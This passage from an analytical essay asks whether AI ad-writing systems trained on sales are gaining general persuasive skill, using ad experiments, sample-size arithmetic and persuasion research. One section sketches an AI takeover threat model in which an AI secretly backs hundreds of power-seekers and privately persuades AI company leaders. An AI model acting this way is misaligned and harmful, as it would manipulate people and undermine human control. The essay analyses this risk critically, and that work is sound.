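In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a paper from a 2026 conference on web and social media, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested AI-written ads on real users of Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. The ads promoted a Guardian travel article, with separate tests for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Each test compared three AI-written versions personalized for the group with a general AI-written version and an image without text.

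The personalized ads did not reliably get more likes, comments, shares or saves than the others. Adapting the tone to older people reduced their engagement. In a survey of 800 people about the same ads, men, women and young adults most often said they preferred the general version, but it did no better than the others when it ran as a real ad.

The live test was too small to rule out gains like AdLlama's. Each version reached about 500 to 800 people in each group, and roughly 22% of them engaged. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a test with 600 people per version can reliably detect only a difference of about seven percentage points, or 30% of the engagement rate. Detecting a 6.7% relative improvement would take about 12,600 people per version. The study is decent evidence against a large effect of personalization, at least for one travel article and simple categories like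 age and sex, but not against a small one.

Its findings about Meta's delivery system are more useful here. When the researchers set no target audience, the audience for the image without text was 63% men. Adding text in a tone meant for women cut the share of men to 54%. Text that emphasized the parts of the article likely to interest young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%. But two of the three styles of ad written for older people reached fewer of them than the image alone.

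Some of AdLlama's 6.7% improvement may come from finding a better audience. The ads in Meta's training pairs had the same targeting settings, but different texts may still have reached different people. A text could win its pair because the delivery system showed it to people who click on more ads. The ten-week test has a similar problem, since Meta randomized the advertisers and not the people who saw their ads.

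### Steady optimization or a jump?

So far the gains look like steady optimization. Meta, Alibaba and Baidu used different training methods on different kinds of ad, and each gained between 4% and 7% from training on real responses, compared with a similar model without that training. None of the three results stands out from the others, which suggests that none of the companies discovered a powerful new way to influence people.

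Small gains would matter much more if they accumulated over repeated rounds of training. But none of these three companies reported a second round that added as much as the first, and the later results I found don't show one either.

The system that comes closest to continuous training is also Baidu's. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes the longer descriptions under search ads. Baidu has used it since late May 2026, and it serves more than 140,000 advertisers. Part of its reward is a click-through rate predicted by another model, which learns from new clicks every day. Other AI models also comment on its drafts, pointing out missing information and claims that the advertiser's own page doesn't support, and the ad-writing model then revises.

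Revising made the ads more accurate but barely raised their predicted click-through rate. Baidu's previous best system, which had the same rewards but wrote each description in one go, scored 0.73 for faithfulness to the advertiser's page, and its ads had a predicted click-through rate of 12.3%. With revision, these figures rose to 0.87 and 12.4%. The predicted rate was 12.5% one draft before the end, so the final revision seems to have slightly lowered predicted clicks in exchange for accuracy. In these experiments, the writing model learned from a fixed set of a million examples, and only the click predictor was updated with new data. It is still unknown whether a model that kept learning from responses to its own ads would keep improving.

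Meta found a much larger improvement. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI-written message in a test of 50 got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one. Two further tests found gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. These figures alone don't show that AI has become far more persuasive since AdLlama.

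The method explains most of the difference. Meta used an off-the-shelf model, with no further training, to write variations on human messages. A second model, trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests, ranked them, and the first model used the ranking to write new versions. After human review, a live test compared 40 AI-written messages with 10 human ones, gradually moving traffic toward the messages that performed best.

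The AI had four times as many entries as the humans, so it would have had an 80% chance of producing the overall winner even if its messages were no better. In the main test the top six messages were all AI-written, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The ranking model was also unreliable on individual messages, since the one it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. The big gain came from selecting among many messages that were cheap to produce, which is very valuable to an advertiser but did not make the AI a better writer.

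A few percent may still not be the most that training can achieve. The models these companies trained had between 7 and 30 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest models, and they wrote only titles and short blurbs, which leave little room for persuasion. A larger model that learned from its own results over many rounds might do much better.

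## Does a rise in conversions show that a system persuades better?

A rise in conversions is weak evidence that a system has become more persuasive unless a comparison has ruled out other explanations. Many other things raise conversions, and sales vary so much from person to person that even a real improvement in persuasion is hard to detect.

### What else raises conversions

Suppose the bookshop hands its ads to a new AI system and reported conversions rise by a fifth. The new system may still be no more persuasive than the old one.

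| Other explanation | How it could happen | Comparison that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have bought anyway | The ads reach regular customers who were about to order | A randomly chosen group that never sees the ads |
| Timing | The system starts in December | A control group over the same dates, followed for some weeks after the ads stop |
| Price | The new ads come with a discount | Old and new text at the same price |
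| Placement | The ads move to the top of the search results | Old and new text in the same positions |
| Attribution rules | The platform starts crediting ads with purchases up to 28 days after a click, instead of seven | All purchases in the shop's own records, among people randomly shown or not shown the ads |
| Switching between near-identical products | The system steers buyers from one paperback edition of a novel to another | Total sales of both editions |
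| Audience | The platform shows the new text to keener readers | The same mix of people for both texts, which requires choosing the person first and then the text at random |

An attribution rule determines which purchases an ad gets credit for, and a generous rule can make a useless ad look excellent. Lewis and Rao (2013) report in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* that when eBay paused its ads on searches that included its own name, most of the people who would have clicked the ad clicked the ordinary link to eBay instead. On other searches, eBay switched ads off in randomly chosen regions and estimated that the ads caused 0.44% of its sales. By that estimate, eBay lost 68 cents on every dollar it spent on them, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small profit.

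The online textbook *Case Studies in Advertising* explains that companies favor their best markets, peak seasons and most promising launches when they advertise, so comparing sales before and after a campaign makes the ads look more effective than they are.

Getting a shopper to switch products is different because the system does influence a choice. But a shopper who doesn't care which edition of *Emma* arrives gives up nothing by taking the recommended one, so a system could succeed at this nearly every time without being able to sell the book to anyone who didn't want it.

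Even in a randomized test, one ad may beat another because of which readers the platform showed it to, as may have happened with the pairs of ads that Meta used to train AdLlama. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) warns advertisers and researchers against presenting such tests as balanced experiments. Meta's lift tests, which the Marketing Science Institute (2026) describes as measuring an ad's true incremental effect, don't show which of two texts persuades better.

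### Why true effects are hard to see

Even with a proper control group, advertisers struggle to measure the effect of their ads. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on ads. Most reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser could not tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

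The 2013 version of the paper explains why using a typical campaign, based on median figures from the retail experiments. The ads cost $0.14 per person, and the shop makes a gross profit of 50 cents on each dollar of sales. For a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by $0.35 per person, which brings in $0.175 of gross profit. Average sales over the two weeks are $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

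The rule of thumb for sample sizes also works for amounts of money, with the variance of sales, σ², in place of p(1 − p):

n = 16σ²/d²

With σ = $75 and d = $0.35, the advertiser needs about 730,000 people in each group to detect that the ads had any effect. Telling a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of $0.07, which takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million per group.

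Testing whether a new ad writer is more persuasive than the old one is even harder. Suppose the new writer's ads cause 6.7% more extra sales than the old ads did, a figure borrowed from AdLlama's gain in clicks. The difference is then about $0.023 per person, and detecting it would take more than 160 million people per version. Using people's past purchases to predict their spending reduced the variance by up to 40% in Lewis and Rao's experiments, but even with that reduction the test would need nearly 100 million people per version. A tester who counts only purchases that the platform credits to the ad needs far fewer people, but has to trust the platform's attribution rule.

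Most of Lewis and Rao's 25 experiments were too small to answer the questions a business would ask. Ten could reliably detect whether the ads had any effect. Three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

Companies can't get around this by studying ordinary sales records instead of running experiments. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 of profit, the ad pays for itself by persuading one person in 6,000. Lewis and Rao calculate that if the people who see the ad were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the ad's effect. Ten points is a large gap, but if viewers would have bought at a rate of 1.1% without the ad and everyone else at 1%, the difference would still be six times the ad's effect, more than enough to make a useless ad look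 highly effective. The president of comScore, a company that measures web audiences, once called it "straightforward" to compare people who had seen an ad with people who hadn't, and reported a 300% improvement by this method.

This noise can also hide a real improvement in persuasion, so flat sales don't show that a system has stopped improving. But a huge improvement would be hard to miss. If an ad doubled average spending from $7 to $14 and the standard deviation stayed the same, about 1,800 people per group would be enough to detect it. A company with a control group would therefore notice quickly if its ads could make people buy almost anything.

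### What 432 experiments found

*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) pools 432 experiments from Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites. The experiments ran from June to September 2015, covered 431 advertisers and averaged four million users each. Google assigned 70% of users to see the ads and held back 30% as a control group, using a simulated ad auction to identify which control users would have seen them.

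The ads clearly worked. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 16.6% and conversions by 8.1%. Of the 184 experiments that recorded conversions, 53 found a statistically significant increase, when chance alone would have produced about five. But results for most campaigns ranged from a drop of 8.9% to a rise of 83.4%, and much of that spread was noise.

An 8.1% increase is a small change in what people do. If 1,000 people in a million would have converted without the ads, the typical campaign adds 81. *Inferno* (Johnson, 2023), a later guide to running such experiments, calls the effects of display ads "tiny".

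Some of these gains may also have been temporary. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer followed 89 of the more successful campaigns for four weeks after the ads stopped. The lead in visits over the control group kept growing in 58% of them. It shrank in 32%, which suggests that those ads had partly brought forward visits that people would have made later. They labeled this part of the analysis preliminary.

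The advertisers had medium or large budgets and had chosen to run experiments, so they were not a random sample. Some of their campaigns aimed to improve the brand's image rather than make immediate sales, so the results may understate what ads can do when selling is the only goal.

There is also an economic reason to expect small effects. A display ad costs so little that it can pay for itself by persuading very few people, and advertisers can keep buying more until the last ones barely cover their cost. The results therefore show the effects of cheap ads that people barely notice, and they are poor evidence about the effects of a half-hour conversation with an AI. The next section covers research on television advertising, which helps show whether more expensive ads are much more effective.

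### Does direct-response selling escape this?

Direct-response marketing asks for an order on the spot, for example through a letter with an order form or an online ad with a "buy now" button. Its defenders argue that the studies that find small effects are mostly about brand advertising, which tries to improve how people feel about a company over time. They say direct marketers have tested letters and ads against each other for decades and seen the difference immediately in their revenue.

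A message's effect on sales is easier to measure when people can buy only by responding to it. Suppose a company sells a new gardening course only through an order form in its letters. It sends one letter to 10,000 people and gets 100 orders, and sends another to 10,000 similar people and gets 150. By the usual sample-size rule, it needed about 7,900 people per letter to detect this difference reliably. There is almost no background noise because every order comes from a letter, whereas a department store has thousands of customers who never noticed its ads. Lewis and Rao say their results don't necessarily apply to small firms, new products or direct-response television ads.

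Skeptics reply that the 432 experiments tested online ads that linked directly to the seller's website, and that they counted what people did there. The typical effect was still small. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the conversions included sign-ups and searches for a nearby shop as well as purchases, and Google did not share which campaigns were meant to sell directly.

Judging by the gardening letters, both sides seem partly right. The second letter got 50% more orders, a large gain for a marketer, but it changed what only one recipient in 200 did, and 98.5% of recipients still didn't buy. Direct-response sellers can measure their effects with little difficulty, but those effects may still be small. The second letter may also have won by explaining the course better to people who already wanted to learn gardening, without changing anyone's tastes.

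### From clicks to purchases, and from purchases to benefit

Most published gains from training ad writers are in clicks. Extra clicks usually lead to purchases at a lower rate than a shop's normal clicks do. Johnson and colleagues found that a campaign that raised website visits by 10% typically raised conversions by only 5–7%, probably because people who need an ad to visit a website are less interested in what it sells.

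If AdLlama's extra clicks led to purchases at 50–70% of the normal rate, the bookshop's 40 extra sales would fall to between 20 and 28. This estimate is rough because Johnson and colleagues compared ads with no ads, whereas Meta compared two ad writers.

Clicks can also understate an ad's effect. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) points out that clicks miss people who see an ad and later buy without clicking on it. Training a system on clicks does not reward this kind of influence, even if it is worth more to the seller.

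A purchase can also be bad for the customer. Someone may buy an expensive edition of a book because an ad falsely implied that the cheap one was abridged, and the shop would record that sale as a conversion like any other. In a milder case, Baidu's ads became less accurate once training stopped rewarding accuracy.

To find out whether buyers benefited, the shop could compare refunds, complaints and repeat purchases among people randomly shown the old or new ads. It could also ask buyers after three months whether they would buy the book again. These results matter more than sales for judging whether the system's persuasion is dangerous. If customers are as happy as before, the system may just have become better at matching people with books. A rise in both sales and regret would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the system can get people to act against their own interests. Even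 then, the system might only have learned to lie about the product, which takes little skill.

### How much should a sales gain change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a commercial system has general persuasive skill, meaning skill that works on political beliefs as well as on shopping. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing some evidence E is

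P(skill | E) = P(E | skill) × P(skill) / [P(E | skill) × P(skill) + P(E | no skill) × P(no skill)]

First, suppose sales rise, and that this would happen 60% of the time if the system had the skill and 40% of the time if it didn't, since better targeting or a good season could also cause it. The probability that the system has the skill rises only from 5% to 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95), or about 7%.

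Suppose researchers run the political test described earlier, and a model trained only on sales passes if it clearly out-persuades an untrained copy. Suppose also that the model would pass 60% of the time if it has the skill and 3% of the time if it doesn't. A pass would then raise the probability that it has the skill from 5% to 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95), or about 51%.

A skilled system has a 60% chance of producing each kind of evidence. The political test is more informative only because an unskilled system would rarely pass it. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a skilled system produces the evidence divided by the probability that an unskilled one does, is 1.5 for the sales gain and 20 for the test.

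Repeated sales gains are not independent evidence that a system persuades better, because a better targeting system could raise conversions every quarter for two years. Eight independent gains would multiply the odds by about 26, more than the test does, but eight with the same possible cause may be little stronger evidence than one. Lewis and Rao reach a similar conclusion about estimating the return on a single campaign, saying that updating on the result "would essentially return the prior".

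A sales gain is more informative when the comparison is better controlled. If price, placement, timing and audience were the same and a control group had ruled out people who would have bought anyway, the chance that a system without general persuasive skill would show a gain might fall from 40% to 15%. The probability that the system has general persuasive skill would then rise from 5% to about 17%. It would probably not rise much further, because a narrow talent for writing about books could produce the same gain even in a perfect sales experiment.

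An indicator of dangerous persuasion skill is informative if a system without that skill would rarely produce it. Ad revenue and the number of businesses using AI to write their ads are poor indicators, because both would rise anyway as the tools got cheaper. If a sales-trained system changed people's political views in a randomized test, that would be a good indicator, even if its sales had not risen.

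## Is there a ceiling on how far people can be persuaded?

Online display ads change very few people's behavior, and perhaps even a much better persuader could not do much more. A persuasion ceiling is a limit on how far any message or conversation can move people, however skilled the persuader. If the ceiling is low, companies could train their ad writers for years without producing a dangerously skilled persuader.

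Skeptics give four different reasons to expect a low ceiling:

1. Words have little force compared with habits, prices and what people already know.
2. People evolved to resist being misled.
3. Success depends mostly on circumstances that no persuader can predict.
4. Audiences learn to recognize a tactic, which then stops working.

### How much force do messages have?

Television ads cost more than banner ads and are harder to ignore, so one might expect them to have a larger effect. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 established American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks. It compared weekly sales in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014 with the amount of advertising people in each local TV market saw.

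Companies advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between stores, seasonal patterns and national trends. Much of the remaining variation comes from the way TV stations sell ads. Companies buy as much as 80% of their slots well in advance, often in bulk, so one city may see more of a brand's ads in a given week for reasons that have nothing to do with demand there. The basic model is

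log(sales) = β · log(1 + A) + effects of price, season and so on

where A is the stock of advertising that people have seen. It counts this week's ads in full, last week's at 90%, the week before's at 81%, and so on for a year. The elasticity β is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%.

The median brand had an advertising elasticity of 0.014, so permanently doubling its advertising would raise its sales by about 1% (2^0.014 ≈ 1.01). At the median price elasticity in the same study, a price cut of about 0.6% would raise sales by the same amount. Two-thirds of the advertising estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a 30% profit margin, only about a third of brands earned back what they spent on TV ads. The estimates hold the main competitors' advertising constant, so rivals' ads don't explain these results.

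These results put a low limit on the effect of showing people more ads, but better ads might still have a larger effect. Someone who has seen a cola ad fifty times probably learns nothing from the fifty-first, but might still respond to a different ad. Shapiro and colleagues leave open the possibility that better ad copy or targeting could make TV advertising profitable.

A test of persuasive skill has to change the persuader and keep everything else the same. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 language models. They ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to probably at least 300 billion for the largest, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues. The researchers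 randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one AI-written message, one human-written message or none, and asked how much they agreed with the policy.

A message from a model of average size moved agreement by 5.8 percentage points. Making the model ten times larger added about 2.9 points, so growing from 7 to 70 billion parameters helped as much as growing from 70 to 700 billion would. The best-fitting curve was even flatter for the largest models. It implied that a model with 30 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by only 1.25 points, and that the ceiling for such messages is about 12 points. A curve that fitted somewhat worse allowed a gain of perhaps 5 points. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

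This apparent ceiling may reflect models having learned to write a competent essay, rather than a limit on how far an essay can persuade readers. Many of the small models' messages were incoherent, off topic or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. The largest models already got full marks for writing coherently on the right side, so they could not improve further on that measure. The models also had no training in persuasion, which is another reason the flattening curve may not show a ceiling.

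### Did people evolve to resist persuasion?

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues argue that people have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental habits for checking what others tell them. If listeners had been easy to mislead, speakers would have exploited them until listening stopped being worthwhile. People therefore compare a claim with what they already know and consider who is making it and why.

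Evolution presumably also favored good persuaders. This gives skeptics another argument, because it suggests humans are already much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, which hardly mattered to our ancestors. An AI would then have less room to surpass us in persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), offers a partial test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. Of the strategies tested, telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experience, both did worse than the simple instruction.

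People responded to apparent evidence more than to clever framing, which is roughly what vigilance predicts. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants evidently wanted reasons but couldn't check them all in nine minutes, especially when a model made many claims. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 factual claims per conversation.

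Vigilance may also rely on cues that work poorly with machines. For example, a long, careful letter from a bookseller is a sign that the bookseller took some trouble, but a chatbot can easily write a thousand such letters. Resistance to persuasion is probably real, but it seems to protect people much better from claims they can check than from a large number of plausible ones.

### Is success too unpredictable for skill to matter?

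Some skeptics think persuasion has a low skill ceiling, like tic-tac-toe, where a genius has no advantage because any careful adult soon plays perfectly. In chess, by contrast, better players keep winning. The skeptics think luck and circumstance matter much more in persuasion than the persuader's talent. Politicians who look like geniuses usually rose to power once, in one country, at a moment that suited them. Salespeople depend heavily on finding the right customers and trying often.

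There is good evidence that success is hard to predict. In the TV study, Shapiro and colleagues found that a brand's product category was almost no help in predicting how well its ads worked. Meta's ranking model was also poor at predicting which message would do best. In the single-message experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which message a reader got mattered more than which model wrote it. Messages by the same model on the same issue typically differed from their average by 3.4 points, while models of the same size typically differed by only 1 point.

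The same spread leaves room for improvement, though. The best of ten randomly drawn messages is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5 points here, which would nearly double the average effect. A system that could pick out that message in advance would be much more persuasive without writing anything new. The gain is probably smaller than 5 points for large models, because some of the spread comes from off-topic messages written by small models.

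Luck also matters less to someone who can try many times. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it makes money because it has a small advantage on every spin. An advertising platform can similarly profit from a small advantage repeated over many attempts to sell, but someone who wants to win a particular election has only one chance. Unpredictability therefore limits political persuasion more than selling.

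### Do audiences learn?

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people build up "persuasion knowledge" over their lives. A shopper who has seen "only two left" on the same page every day for a month learns what the message is for and starts to ignore it. If audiences learn to recognize new tactics as fast as persuaders invent them, the tactics can keep changing without becoming more effective.

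In the 1980s, researchers tested ads for 141 brands by randomly varying what households saw on cable TV, and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products. The average in the newer TV study is 0.023, about half that. Shapiro and colleagues consider this consistent with a decline in TV advertising's effectiveness over three decades.

It is weak evidence that audiences learned, because people also had more channels to watch and more screens to look at during the ads. The methods differed too, and each of the older tests probably included no more than 3,000 households. The shrinking advantage of Alibaba's AI-written titles may be a more recent case of this learning, but it could have other causes.

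Even if audiences learn, they learn about tactics they have noticed. A closed-loop system that gets new responses every day can drop a tactic as soon as it weakens, perhaps long before most shoppers could describe it. Wear-out then forces persuaders to keep replacing their tactics more than it limits how far they can persuade people, and it most hinders those who are slow to change.

### Could a better persuader get around these limits?

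All of these results are averages, and an average can hide a few very susceptible people. An average shift of 5.8 points could mean that everyone moved by about 6, or that one person in ten moved by 58 and the rest not at all. Researchers could probably tell these apart, because the second pattern would spread people's answers out much more. But if only one person in a thousand moved by 58 points, the average would rise by less than 0.1, and no experiment described here would detect it. One in a thousand of Meta's daily users is 3.6 million people. Platforms' delivery systems select for people who respond, so they could target this group without anyone intending it.

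A limit on how persuasive one message can be also may not apply to a conversation, in which the persuader can answer objections. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. About 40% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

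*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reports two studies on controversial American issues in which interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. People may be harder to persuade on issues they have often heard argued. Conversation seems to raise the limit in some settings, but 41–52% is far from the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

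Part of the gain may come from fitting more information into the exchange. Across strategies in the conversation experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. In the later contest with experts, Clark reports that coached humans could tie an AI restricted to human speed and message length. If information accounts for most of the persuasion, a person's reading time and patience limit how far they can be persuaded, and a one-line ad can persuade them very little.

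A more ambitious reply is that a single system could combine the strengths of many human persuaders. One salesperson does well with anxious customers, another with proud ones. Suppose 20 persuaders can each win over a different 5% of the population. A system that could imitate all 20, and could tell which one would work on each person, could win over everyone. If it had to pick one at random for each person, it would win over only 5% on average, the same as any one of them.

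So far, AI systems seem to gain little persuasive power from personal data. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal data about each reader but detected no persuasive advantage for its tailored messages over untailored ones. In the conversation experiments, personal data added only 0.4 points on average. Those models had details such as people's age, party and initial opinion. Years of someone's purchases and private messages might reveal more, though nobody has shown that they do. Some human persuaders also use methods that text can't copy, such as a cult leader cutting recruits off from their friends.

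Finally, advertisers may have missed the best techniques despite decades of testing. Suppose an ad has ten features, such as its tone and opening line, with five options for each. A human team might test a few hundred of the almost ten million combinations. But if each feature works independently of the others, there are only 50 options to test, and advertisers have probably tried them all. A large undiscovered gain would have to come from features that work only in combination. AI models trained to write ads are well placed to find such combinations, yet those at Meta, Alibaba and Baidu gained only a few percent. This suggests that none are easy to find in short ads, though long conversations have had far less testing.

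### Would a slight advantage be enough?

Some people who worry about AI takeover think the height of the ceiling hardly matters. They point out that people have taken control of countries largely by persuading others, so an AI only slightly better than the best of them could do the same. It could support many ambitious people at once and drop those who failed. It could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did through years of exile before war and revolution gave him his chance. Or it could ignore the public and focus on persuading a few unusually powerful people, such as the heads of AI companies.

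One objection is that other people want power too, and they push back when a rival starts to win. Suppose two campaigns argue opposite sides of a question, and the weaker one moves voters by 5 points while the stronger one moves them by 5.5, or 10% more. If their effects simply subtract, the stronger campaign gains half a point, which matters only in a close vote. Silencing its opponent would therefore gain it another 5 points, ten times as much as it gains from being more persuasive.

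This objection is weaker if an AI system supports many people at once. As a rough calculation, suppose taking power requires winning ten contests in a row. Someone with even odds in each has about a 0.1% chance of winning all ten, and someone with a 55% chance in each has about 0.25%. If the system backed 200 such people independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18% with even odds and 40% with a 55% chance in each contest.

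The advantage in persuasion roughly doubles the danger, but most of the danger comes from making 200 attempts. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the attempts would not be independent in practice. If one failed and someone traced it back to the AI, the others would become much harder. The AI would need secrecy and patience at least as much as persuasive skill.

Competition limits persuasion only when people hear from more than one side. Voters hear from rival campaigns, and shoppers see ads from many shops. But when an executive discusses a decision privately with an AI assistant for months, there may be nobody to argue the other side. A slight advantage in persuasion is probably not very dangerous in a public debate between equally equipped sides, but it could be dangerous in private, when someone is making a decision that is hard to reverse.

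### What would a ceiling look like in data?

If there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded, persuasion should eventually stop improving even as models get larger, train for more rounds and learn more about each person. A test for this limit has to keep the channel the same, because a switch from text to voice could otherwise look like an increase in skill.

The experiments by Hackenburg and his various co-authors give a first picture:

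| What increases | Channel | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters | One message | Less than 1 (extrapolated) |
| Personal data | One message | None detected |
| Computing power used in training, ten times as much | Conversation | 1.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | Conversation | 0.3 (could be chance) |
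| Letting a reward model pick the best of at least 12 replies, open models | Conversation | 2.3 |
| The same, with models that companies had already refined | Conversation | 0.6 |
| Personal data | Conversation | 0.4 |

The gains are small, but they don't yet establish a ceiling. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, raising the effect of a conversation from 10 to 20 points would take about two million times as much. That is a serious practical obstacle for one method, but it doesn't measure how far people can be persuaded. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues treated as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently, so people who talked to the less persuasive version had clearly not reached their limit.

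Better evidence of a ceiling would be several methods reaching the same maximum effect. If larger models, further training and richer personal data all levelled off at about 15 points in a ten-minute text chat, the audience or the channel would more likely be the limit than any one method. But the scale can also cause a plateau, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10. The single-message experiment avoided most of this problem by using issues on which average opinion was moderate.

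The table also has no row for repeated training, which matters most for a closed loop. Researchers could train a model on its own conversations for several rounds and test each version on new people. If the gains halved each round, from 3 points to 1.5 to 0.75, they would approach a total of 6 and suggest a ceiling for that method, whereas a steady 3 points per round would suggest that the model could still become much more persuasive.

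Such an experiment would have to be large. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, then by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 1,100 people per version, and detecting a gain of 0.75 points takes nearly 18,000. A study with 2,000 people per version would miss most gains below 2 points, and could report a ceiling while the model was still improving.

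## Why is a small purchase easier to change than a political belief?

Few people care much which edition of *Emma* they buy, so a small nudge can decide the matter. The same people may have voted for one party for 30 years. If an AI system trained on book sales fails to change their votes, either its skill doesn't apply to political beliefs, or it applies in full but has little effect on people who have already made up their minds. The second possibility is much less reassuring, because the system could still sway undecided people.

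### Learning without caring

Involvement is how much a decision matters to a person and therefore how carefully they think about it. In a speech, *The Impact of Television Advertising*, Krugman (1965) used this idea to explain why TV ads evidently sold things even though viewers rarely felt persuaded by them and nobody could show that ads changed attitudes before they changed purchases.

Krugman argued that viewers learn ads much as they learn nonsense syllables. People who see four commercials in a row remember the first and last best, a pattern also typical of meaningless material. They don't argue with a soap ad because they don't care enough to. After many repetitions, a different quality of the brand comes to mind first, such as being modern instead of reliable. This change has no visible effect until they are choosing a soap, and they may form a better opinion of the brand only after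 buying it.

On subjects people care about, Krugman expected the more familiar order, in which conscious argument changes opinions, which then change behavior. He thought this took very different skills, so advertising agencies might be "of little use in the Cold War" or even in a moderately heated presidential campaign. His argument is an early version of the view that selling is a narrow skill.

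But Krugman also thought that many people cared no more about public affairs, such as the work of the United Nations, than about soap. He cited the psychologist E. L. Hartley's suggestion that Hitler did less to increase anti-Semitism in Germany than to make existing anti-Semitism more prominent in how people saw everyday life. If Hartley was right, changing what comes to mind first can do terrible political damage without changing anyone's beliefs.

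### The razor experiment

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a more detailed theory, the elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration is their word for thinking about the merits of a message's claims. People who are willing and able to do this take the "central route", where good arguments persuade them and bad ones put them off. Everyone else takes the "peripheral route" and relies on simple cues, such as whether they like the person in the ad. The theory predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and are a better guide to behavior.

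Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tested this on 160 students at the University of Missouri. Each student read a booklet of 12 magazine ads, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Involvement: half the students expected to choose a razor as a free gift afterward and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast.
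- Arguments: the strong version of the ad claimed, for example, that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version said that it floated and came in various colors.
- Endorsers: the ad showed either two famous athletes or two ordinary people from Bakersfield, California.

The students then rated the razor on a scale from −4 to +4. Averaging the published results for each group gives these effects, in points on that scale:

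| Change to the ad | Students expecting a razor | Students expecting toothpaste |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Athletes instead of ordinary people | −0.2 (could be chance) | +1.1 |

The quality of the arguments mattered more than three times as much to students who had a razor to choose as to those who didn't, and athlete endorsements swayed only those who didn't. A system trained on the responses of people who barely care would therefore learn much more about choosing endorsers than about making arguments. Its messages might even backfire with a more careful audience, because students who had a razor to choose disliked the advertised one after reading weak arguments for it.

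The results fit Krugman's theory less well. He expected ads to change uninvolved people's behavior before their attitudes, but the athletes in the ad improved these students' opinion of the razor without making them more likely to say they would buy it. This is a rather weak test of his theory, though, because the students saw the ad once and weren't shopping, while Krugman was writing about repeated ads and real purchases.

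The experiment also involved much lower stakes than politics, since "high involvement" meant caring about a free disposable razor. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) used an issue instead of a product and again found that cues about the source mattered more when involvement was low. That makes it more likely that the theory applies to public questions, but students' opinions on an issue a researcher gave them may still be much weaker than party loyalties.

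Some people who discuss politics with a chatbot may not be weighing its arguments carefully (the central route). Petty and colleagues report that the number of arguments alone can persuade people who have little personal stake in the issue. Chatbots made many factual claims in the British conversation experiments, and that number may have been enough to persuade some participants.

### Six differences between a paperback and a vote

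Involvement is only part of what separates a small purchase from a political belief. At least six things make the purchase easier to change:

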